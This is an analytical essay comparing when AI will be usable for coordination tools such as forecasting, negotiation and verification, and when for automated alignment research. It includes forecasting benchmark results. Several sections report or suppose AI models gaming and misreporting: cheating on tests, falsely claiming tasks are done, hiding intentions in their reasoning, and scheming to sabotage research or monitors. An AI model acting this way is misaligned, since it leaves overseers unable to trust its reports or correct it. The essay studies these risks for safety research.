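# Which becomes usable first: AI that helps people coordinate and restrain AI development, or AI that can do alignment research

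## What are the two uses of AI, and when has either arrived?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Today's methods may not work on systems much more capable than people, and AI companies keep building more capable systems. One response is to do the research faster. Another is capability restraint, which means slowing, pausing or limiting the development of more capable AI, whether by one actor alone or by several together.

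In the literature, "AI labor" means the cognitive work that AI systems do in place of people. Developers could use this labor for alignment research, by having AI propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. They could also use it for coordination tools, which are AI systems that help companies and states forecast dangers, negotiate or mediate agreements to slow down, and verify that others are slowing down too. Slowing down would leave more time for alignment research. Computing power, staff and leaders' attention are scarce, so it matters which use becomes available first.

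### Why both are wanted

A simple model of the situation comes from Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes on this subject in his own name. He gives every developer two marks on a single scale of capability. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far, and the "safety range" is the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Trouble starts when the frontier passes the range. Three "security factors" keep that from happening:

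- Safety progress extends the safety range.
- Risk evaluation keeps track of both marks and forecasts where the next step of development will put them.
- Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the next step would be unsafe.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that helps the explorers spot it, and capability restraint is the discipline to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

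Alignment research is the core of safety progress, while coordination tools mostly serve the other two factors. The two uses overlap, though. For example, an experiment showing that a model deceives its overseers is both alignment research and risk evaluation, and it may also lead a government to act. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes using AI labor to gain time, partly through demonstrations of risk that make people more willing to make sacrifices for coordination.

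The model also simplifies a lot. A reader of Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith had already acknowledged this and kept the model simple on purpose. Still, the objection points to why restraint is hard, since a cautious company can stop without stopping the others. If it has a lead, it can "burn" the lead on safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

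Restraint among rivals depends heavily on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries and made-up odds. If the first country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the chance of human extinction is 50%. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. If the rival is rushing anyway, the first country does better to rush too, since that lowers the risk and lets it shape what follows. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk for a stronger position if humanity survives, which can easily be a bad choice. It is therefore stable for both countries to race, and also for both to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Tools for negotiation and verification could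 matter a lot in a stag hunt, because they change what each side can reasonably expect. They would do much less about a government that rushes because it does not believe in the danger, though good forecasts might persuade it if it trusted them.

Even if restraint succeeds, it probably will not last indefinitely, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power required halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The rate might fall during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or rise if AI took over the research. Carlsmith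 guesses that a large coalition could maintain restraint for at least a few years, possibly a fair amount longer, but doubts it could do so for decades. Someone would have to use that time well for alignment research, and human alignment researchers are few and slow.

Fast alignment research does not remove the need for restraint either. Carlsmith worries most about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. If alignment research stays at human speed during that loop, it falls behind. Even if AI speeds up alignment research too, the research still needs some time at each step, and rushing it during the acceleration would be dangerous.

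People who accept all of this still disagree about which use to emphasize. Carlsmith wants serious work on both, but he regards automated alignment research as the most important use of AI labor for safety, in part because he doubts that long global pauses are achievable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nearly reverse this emphasis. They would halt development and raise human intelligence first, because they think people at their present level should not attempt the technical problem at all. An AI that does alignment research early would do little to reassure anyone who holds that view.

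### Forethought's three clusters

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a more detailed inventory of useful tools in March 2025. *AI Tools for Existential Security* sorts the applications by the step they help with: seeing a challenge, agreeing on what to do about it, and doing it.

| Cluster | Examples | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions | People see what is coming and avoid large mistakes |
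| Coordination-enabling | Automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Groups reach agreements that they could not otherwise reach or trust |
| Risk-targeted | Automated alignment research, information security, screening for pandemic pathogens | Specialists deal with a particular danger directly |

Automated alignment research sits in the third cluster. The coordination tools that matter for restraint come from the first two, since parties who cannot foresee a danger have little reason to negotiate over it. Information security is harder to place. Forethought lists it as risk-targeted, but one of its main benefits is that companies and states can more easily agree not to race when nobody can steal the most powerful models.

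Two later Forethought pieces make the first two clusters more concrete. *Design sketches* (2026) describes a service that would answer questions about the future as readily as a search engine, with the skill of a superforecaster (someone with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts). *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds AI systems that would act as trusted intermediaries, so that parties can use sensitive information without disclosing it widely. Both pieces offer designs for things people might build, not evidence that they work.

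The tools can also do harm. A small group could use better coordination to take power from everyone else, and a tool that makes commitments credible also does so for threats.

Forethought also argues that the order of arrival is not fixed. General progress in AI will eventually bring many of these applications, but people can speed up a particular one by collecting training data for it, building good tests of its performance, or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for it. This might save only weeks or months for a commercially attractive tool, and perhaps years for a neglected one. When AI is advancing quickly, even a small gain could bring a protective capability before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. The argument applies to both negotiation software and alignment research, so it does not favour either, but it does mean the order depends partly on what people choose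 to work on.

### What counts as AI that can do alignment research

AI systems have been doing pieces of alignment research for some time. Carlsmith noted in March 2025 that they already graded outputs during training, labelled models' internal components for researchers who study how models work, and checked other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. These tasks are useful, but they are far less than an automated researcher would do.

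The more demanding milestone is the alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"), a term Carlsmith takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. That work includes empirical research, which researchers can check by experiment, and conceptual research, such as threat models and overall safety arguments, which people can judge only through thought and argument. Carlsmith expects the empirical part to be easier to automate because experiments give feedback, and he would count automating that part alone as a huge win.

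To qualify, an AI must do the research "safely" as well as do "all" of it. An AI with the ability could still fail to qualify, for instance because it is scheming (hiding its aims and misleading its overseers to gain power) and sabotages the research. Its developers might also be unable to tell its good work from its bad, and so never get it to produce good work reliably. Carlsmith worries about these cases more than about a lack of ability, because he expects that any AI able to take control from humans could also do top-level alignment research, so the ability should exist somewhere before it is too late.

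The argument for aiming at an alignment MVP is that it cannot be harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would itself qualify as one. If humans could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP and use it to finish the job. They might also succeed with an MVP even if they could not do so unaided. The argument does not establish that either approach would work. An MVP that only matches top humans would add speed and numbers, which may not be enough if the problem is too hard for research at that level.

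An alignment MVP can do all the research while humans still supervise it, whereas "hand-off" is the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the research's quality or safety. With an MVP, the AI could keep working while people read the results as they arrive and step in only where they find a fault, provided they find it in time. Hand-off takes far more trust in the AI because it removes this check. People sometimes confuse the two, so two people who agree about what AI systems can do may still give very different dates for "AI that does alignment research" because one means the MVP and the other means hand-off.

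Carlsmith lists AI labor that helps significantly to make a global pause possible as a milestone beside automated alignment research. On the coordination side, this is a closer counterpart to an alignment MVP than a forecasting assistant that saves a policy analyst some time. If we compared a modest version of one use with the full version of the other, the modest one would arrive first simply because of how we had defined them.

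### Three stages of arrival

Carlsmith's essays hint at both answers to which comes first. *AI for AI safety* suggests, in a single sentence and without argument, that AI might help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. His later essay on restraint describes it as "an especially political problem" that depends on the decisions of people and institutions, so large amounts of AI labor may do less for it. These claims are compatible, because a coordination tool could be easy to build and still have little effect.

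AI for either use can arrive in three senses. First, a tool works in tests. Later, perhaps, it becomes reliable enough for high-stakes use, where mistakes are serious and someone may be trying to cause them. At some point, the people whose decisions matter use it. Whether coordination or alignment research is ahead can change from one event to the next, partly because of how easily developers can check a tool's work while training it.

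Forethought envisions an AI inspector that reads a state's confidential records and reveals only whether the state is keeping an agreement. An early version might do well in a trial with records that researchers have prepared. Doing well when the stakes are high would be harder, because the inspected government may doctor the records or tamper with the software. Even a system that withstood such interference could not be used until both governments agreed to it.

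An AI agent that designs and runs experiments on how to stop models from cheating at their tasks might pass its tests later than the inspector, because a research project has many steps and an early error can spoil all the later ones. Making the agent reliable could be just as hard, because researchers must be able to rule out that it is misleading them. But the company that built it can use it immediately, without a rival's permission. On these assumptions, the research agent comes into use first even though the inspector passes its tests first. The company might even use the agent before it is reliable, which would be dangerous.

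A common measure for the first stage is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes. David Demitri Africa applies the measure to alignment research and estimates that horizons of around a week would let people delegate open-ended empirical work in machine learning, though not a full research cycle. The measure suits research projects better than mediation between governments, where the length of the task is seldom the main difficulty. Even an 80% time horizon is weak evidence of reliability, since one failure in five is far too many for an arms inspector or for a safety result that a company plans to rely on.

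The last stage depends on much besides AI. Forethought points out that for some applications the main obstacle to adoption will be something other than the underlying AI technology, such as a poor interface, lack of trust in the product, missing privacy safeguards, or unprepared institutions. The essay *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, which favours tools that strengthen society's ability to cope, concedes that adoption could be very difficult in some important cases, including international coordination.

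## What makes a task early or late for AI to master?

How soon AI masters a task depends heavily on how easily people can check the result. Developers improve a model by rewarding its better attempts, so they need to be able to tell which attempts are better. People who want to rely on the model need to be able to tell too. If a task's results are hard to check, AI may produce fluent attempts for years before it does the task well, or before anyone can tell that it does.

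### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number go up" work, where a clear measurement shows whether things improved. His standard example is how accurately a model predicts internet text. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, has many such measurements, and alignment research has some. For instance, researchers at Anthropic have set up experiments on small models. Each experiment targets one bad behaviour, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief or obeying an instruction hidden in a document, and the number to improve is how often the model misbehaves.

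Work in "normal science" can't be scored with a single number. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation fits the other data and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but researchers can keep correcting their answers through experiments, and in mathematics they can check proofs. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating such work, and a weaker one where experiments are hard to run, as in neuroscience and economics. He classes most empirical alignment research as normal science. One of his examples is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that it kept cheating but hid the intention. Researchers can run experiments like this at computer speed and inspect both the model's behaviour and its internals, which gives them far more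 access than a neuroscientist has to a brain.

That leaves conceptual research, where no experiment or proof settles who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because it made predictions that physicists could test. Work can also leave the category as it becomes testable. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI only in theory, but they can now run experiments on parts of the problem.

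Even honest people disagree about conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If experts cannot settle that, it is unclear whose judgement developers should train an AI to match. But Carlsmith does not conclude that conceptual work must come last. He found the models of early 2025 decent at philosophy, and an AI doing this work would not have to wait for experiments.

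In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute distinguish tasks that are merely fuzzy from those that are also hard to supervise. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy because the criteria are hard to write down, but people do it reliably, so they can train a model to do it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect many such tasks in alignment research, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI.

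### How a check speeds up training and trust

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can train a model to write working code. The model makes many attempts, a program runs each one against a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. A developer can repeat this an enormous number of times without anyone reading the code. If an expert has to read and grade each attempt, the process is slower and more expensive, and experts sometimes disagree.

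Automatic checks have limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of these methods, points out that automatic rewards are less noisy than human ratings but may be rare, since a model that almost never solves a problem has few successes to learn from. They also usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A clear check can also be slow. A company eventually learns whether a business strategy made money, but training on that result would take years per attempt and produce very little data.

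The same check helps people decide when to trust the model. They can use it to compare versions, find where the model fails and record how often it is right. Without a good check on the output, they have to rely on what they know about the process that produced it. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect does not seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. A research supervisor usually has good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but often has less reason to think so about an AI.

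Developers can test how skills carry over from easier tasks to harder ones. If they can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train a model on the easy problems and see whether it also does well on the medium ones. Success would be some evidence that the model would do well on the hard problems too, unless it is scheming and behaves differently when it knows nobody can check.

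In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) try to measure how well tasks across the US economy suit this kind of training. They had language models rate 17,951 work tasks, giving zero to those that need a physical body and scoring the rest on eight features. Three concern checking the work: how someone can verify the result, how often and how precisely feedback arrives, and whether the work leaves a product to inspect. The other five are how easily software can simulate the setting, how much of the relevant information is visible, how varied the cases are, how long the chain of decisions is, and whether software can operate the tools.

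Data entry and payroll clerks rank near the top of this index. Chief executives rank low on it, though they rank high on an older index of exposure to language models, partly because their results are subjective and their surroundings are hard to simulate. The same task can also differ between jobs. Drafting a letter is routine for a legal secretary, but for a chief executive it may be a high-stakes strategic choice. Negotiating a treaty looks much more like the executive's letter. The ratings are only language models' estimates of how feasible training would be, not results from actual training.

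### What goes wrong when the check is weak

Imagine that an AI has to find out whether a new training method makes models more honest, and that a human supervisor grades its report. Carlsmith describes three ways for the grading to fail:

- In reward hacking, the AI cheats to get a good grade, for instance by changing the honesty test so that every model passes.
- In sycophancy, the report itself plays to the supervisor's biases, perhaps by presenting weak evidence as support for the supervisor's favourite theory.
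- In cluelessness, the supervisor reads the report and cannot tell what to make of it.

Sycophancy and reward hacking are more dangerous than a supervisor's inability to judge the work, because they make flawed work appear to have passed. A supervisor who notices that they can't judge the work can at least refuse to rely on it.

Ordinary training can produce both even if the AI has no hidden aim. Training makes errors less likely when the supervisor catches them but may reward those the supervisor misses, so over time more of the remaining errors are ones supervisors do not see. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt making a similar point, that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work because they would lose reward for it. Supervisors cannot easily fix this by asking the AI whether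 it sees any problems. They can usually check a problem it names, but if it says everything is fine, they still don't know whether they have missed an error.

AI models already cheat often when tasks are hard enough. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. These are extreme cases, and people can often catch cheating in coding. Still, the results suggest that models will exploit even fairly clear checks, so there is little reason to expect them to behave better where the checks are vague.

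AIs doing research may also make mistakes that human reviewers are not used to looking for. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check.

Even when each result is sound, people can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI is not scheming. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator starts at even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the AI is scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. AI-written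 papers may be especially likely to share such an assumption because the same model could write all of them.

Most sciences can recover from errors like these because later work exposes them. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiment and a better theory led them to abandon it. A failed capabilities experiment does even less harm, since the company can try again. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

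Researchers hope to strengthen weak checks by having AI help with evaluation, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, people might break a large question into smaller ones, or listen to two AIs argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could judge new string theory research by dividing it up, however finely. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to combine related pieces of evidence. Researchers can at least test the methods, for instance by planting subtle errors in an argument and seeing whether AI helps people find them. This testing is empirical alignment research, so AI that could do it well might later make conceptual work easier to check.

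*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* uses "garbage-in, garbage-out" to summarise a worry it attributes to Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. If people cannot tell good alignment research from bad, an AI that learns from their judgements may repeat their mistakes. This objection applies much more strongly to conceptual research than to experiments, where the results provide some of the feedback.

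### Are coordination tools easier to check?

Carlsmith thinks many other safety uses of AI suffer less from this problem than alignment research does, or at least less than conceptual alignment research. His examples are forecasting, cybersecurity, and mechanisms built into AI chips that monitor how people use computing power. Work in these areas can be tested. Forecasts can be compared with what happens, a security team can hire attackers to see whether they get in, and engineers can run a known job on a chip and compare it with what the monitor reports.

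But Carlsmith also lists futurism and political debate as standard examples of conceptual research, and these sound a lot like forecasting and advice on international agreements. The two claims are compatible because the difference lies in when the answer becomes available. He notes that there is usually a true answer about the future, but people do not have it when they must evaluate the work.

Developers can collect thousands of forecasts about the next month and soon check them against what happened. They can also avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about later events. This makes forecasting unusually easy to practise and grade, though it doesn't show how well AI does it. A forecast about whether AI will escape human control within fifteen years is much closer to philosophy in this respect, because the answer would come too late to train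 on or act on. Many of the questions behind a decision to slow AI development are also conditional. If two governments ask how much a pause would reduce the danger, they can't compare the two outcomes directly, because they will either pause or not.

Advice on a treaty is even harder. If a government rejects a proposed clause, nobody learns whether it would have worked. If the government accepts the clause and the treaty collapses six years later, something else may have caused the collapse. Some parts of the job do have answers that can be checked, such as whether two clauses contradict each other or whether the other side will accept an offer. Developers can also run negotiations between simulated parties as often as they like. For policy debates, Carlsmith similarly suggests simulating a simple civilisation and running its history forward to see what a policy does. Someone would still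 have to judge whether the simulated governments behave enough like real ones, and that judgement is also hard to check.

Carlsmith allows one more exception in a footnote, saying that risk evaluation may be no easier to check than alignment research because the two overlap so much. This removes a good part of coordination tools' advantage, since companies and states deciding whether to slow down mainly want to know how dangerous the next system would be. On this evidence, the components of coordination tools look easier to check than conceptual alignment research, but the overall advice that leaders would want from them does not.

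Adversaries complicate both uses. A scheming AI might sabotage a forecast or a chip monitor as well as alignment research, though Carlsmith expects better checks would make this harder to get away with. He also warns against being too reassured by the record of normal science, which has rarely had to withstand deliberate sabotage by its own researchers. Coordination tools also face human opponents, since a government under inspection may study the inspector's methods and adapt to them.

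### Turning the features into scores

The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict which areas of AI research will be the first to advance ten times faster with AI's help. It compares safety research with capabilities research and leaves out coordination, but it shows how features like these might combine. The author scores ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed up that area more easily. Each score is an average of his own estimate and those of three AI models, with more weight on his own.

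The five safety areas are interpretability (the study of models' internals), alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control (preventing harm even from an AI that intends it) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act) and training efficiency. The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Agent scaffolding scores highest at 7.35, while alignment theory is last at 4.04, which comes from the following numbers:

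| Factor | Weight | Score for alignment theory | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.45 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 25.00 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
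| Total | 8.6 | | 34.76 |

Alignment theory's weighted total of 34.76, divided by the sum of the weights, 8.6, gives a score of 4.04. Most of the total comes from computing power, where alignment theory gets a perfect 10 because theorists need very little of it. This factor measures how much extra labour would help, not whether AI could do the labour, so it makes sense to leave it out if we only want to know how soon AI could master alignment theory. The total then falls to 9.76 and the weights to 6.1, for a score of 1.60, close to the bottom of the scale.

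Dropping the computing factor lowers the safety average to 4.03 and raises the capabilities average to 7.27. Dropping only feedback quality makes the averages almost equal, at 5.94 and 6.02. The author says feedback is the factor that moves him most, and his numbers support this. Because the numbers are his own, they show how much his conclusion depends on feedback, not how much real research depends on it.

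He spent about a week on the model, is unsure of both the weights and the scores, and asks readers to take the result lightly. The model leaves out how much work can run in parallel, where human decisions cause delays, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between areas. An advance in AI might also speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter less. A LessWrong reader of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* objected that it assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity and that progress will continue along current lines. The author agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if advanced AI came from a different approach.

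Another commenter disputed the scores for task length, which on average are about equal for safety and capabilities. Capabilities researchers need to measure what their systems can do. Once an AI can handle tasks that take a week, the obvious test is to give it such tasks, but then each trial takes a long time. The researchers must speed up the trials or find a quicker measurement that predicts the result. The commenter made exceptions for training efficiency, where the AI's ability stays fixed, and pre-training, where text prediction is already a good measurement. Much safety research, however, can use short tests, because researchers could never run the natural long one, which would be to let an AI gain enough power to take over and see whether it does.

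The commenter later decided that this was a point about feedback quality. Task length and feedback quality do seem hard to separate, since long tasks are difficult partly because they delay feedback. But short safety tests give quick results about a substitute for alignment, and researchers still have to judge what those results imply about alignment itself. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement.

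Ben West, a commenter, suggested a missing factor: whether an area benefits from a large quantity of mediocre work. AI control researchers can use many examples of sabotage that would fool only an amateur, while a long list of mediocre ideas for pre-training is of little use. AI can help earlier where people can easily discard its failures, and a bad agreement is harder to discard once a state has signed it.

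### The five tasks compared

Forecasting near events has the best conditions for early progress. Verification also does well in staged trials, but, as with the AI inspector described earlier, reliability may come much later. Empirical alignment research has good feedback but longer projects. Negotiation is closer to conceptual alignment research than the label "coordination tools" suggests, because in both cases people may never learn whether the advice was good. These are rough judgements and not measurements:

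| Task | Speed of feedback | Clarity of feedback | Data | Task length | Tolerance of error | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Days to months for near events, too slow for distant ones | High once the outcome is known | Plentiful for ordinary events, scarce for unprecedented ones | Usually short | High over many questions, low when one forecast decides a policy | Few in tests; interested parties may spread false information |
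| Negotiation | Fast in simulations, years for real treaties | Low, since nobody sees how another deal would have gone | Few treaties, and many talks are secret | Short for one message, months for a whole negotiation | Low between rival states, higher in everyday disputes | The parties, who may bluff or conceal |
| Verification | Fast in staged trials, sometimes never in real use | High when testers know the truth, lower in the field | Easy to generate in trials, few real violations | Short for one check, years for an agreement | Low, since a missed violation or a false accusation can end an agreement | A party that wants to cheat and can study the method |
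| Empirical alignment research | Often hours to weeks | Good for the result, weaker for what it implies about stronger AI | Modest, as the field is young | Hours to months | Fair for one experiment, low when a deployment depends on it | The AI researcher itself, if it is scheming |
| Conceptual alignment research | Slow, or never | Low, since experts disagree | Very little | Long and hard to divide | Low when a safety argument depends on it | The AI researcher itself, with more room to mislead |

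## Can AI forecast the questions on which restraint depends?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast ordinary events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs different forecasts, such as how much a pause would reduce the danger over the next twenty years. Hardly anyone has tested AI on questions like that, and AI did noticeably worse in an early test of "what if" questions.

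### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the score on average. When an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while one who says 95% can expect about 0.18.

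The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses this score in ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain how it works in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Every two weeks FRI publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions", which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. On the leaderboard for the strongest systems, forecasters see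 a recent market price for each market question.

Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so FRI adjusts their scores for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error, which FRI subtracts from the forecaster's squared error. If the market price implies a 70% chance and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04, so their adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a statistical model.

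Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", where higher is better. FRI adds a constant to the adjusted score to bring it back to the usual Brier range, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets about 50.

### The approach to human level

In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 points a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that trend and projected that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They also found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices,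 and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

Outside teams then entered their own systems. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap was down to 0.017 in early 2026 and that the projected date was still November. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions in April, with an index of 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI.

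The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several language models and has another model review the reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement because many concern one-off events.

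"Statistically indistinguishable" is a fairly weak claim. FRI tested for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41, so the gap would be unremarkable if the two were equally accurate. The data are also consistent with either being modestly more accurate. Still, the result came about four months ahead of FRI's central projection and well within the projection's interval.

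In February the forecasting website Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its general community by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their strong records, by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). On September 5th an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. One man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours, spending about $2,000 on computing power and data.

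The best human forecasters may not have entered the Cup, so it is not a strict test of AI against them. Before it ended, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head contests. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

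A stricter contest is Metaculus's FutureEval, in which a team of ten bots and a team of ten Pros answer the same questions. The newest results, from December 2026, are in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
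| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the Pros', and −0.26 means it was about a quarter of one percent lower. The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually.

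The bots therefore nearly matched the Pros about a year before Metaculus projected that bots would overtake them. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Metaculus measures its trend using models that all get the same standard prompt, while the best tournament bots use custom software to do research and combine forecasts.

### How much the parity results prove

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compares steadily improving AI with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and teams of them are more accurate than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but FRI agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters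 for autumn 2026. FRI does not seem to have published the results by early December.

FutureEval largely avoids this problem because the Pros make new forecasts each season and can discuss the questions with one another. It also shows a near-tie, so the old baseline probably doesn't account for the whole result. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post argued that the comparison was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members.

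FRI tests many systems every two weeks, so one could also score well by luck. One superforecaster warned in a survey that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance", according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Luck could easily help the top system, but it is a weaker explanation when many do well. In July's preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, although some came from the same company. Metaculus picks its team of bots using different questions from those it uses to compare them with the Pros, so a bot that qualified by luck should lose its advantage.

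A more serious criticism concerns the market prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have been significantly more accurate than the market if it were the only entry tested (p = 0.004 and 0.017, respectively). Dominus considers it fair to read them that way because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. That is only partly convincing for Cassi, since FRI singled it out for doing well on many of the same questions.

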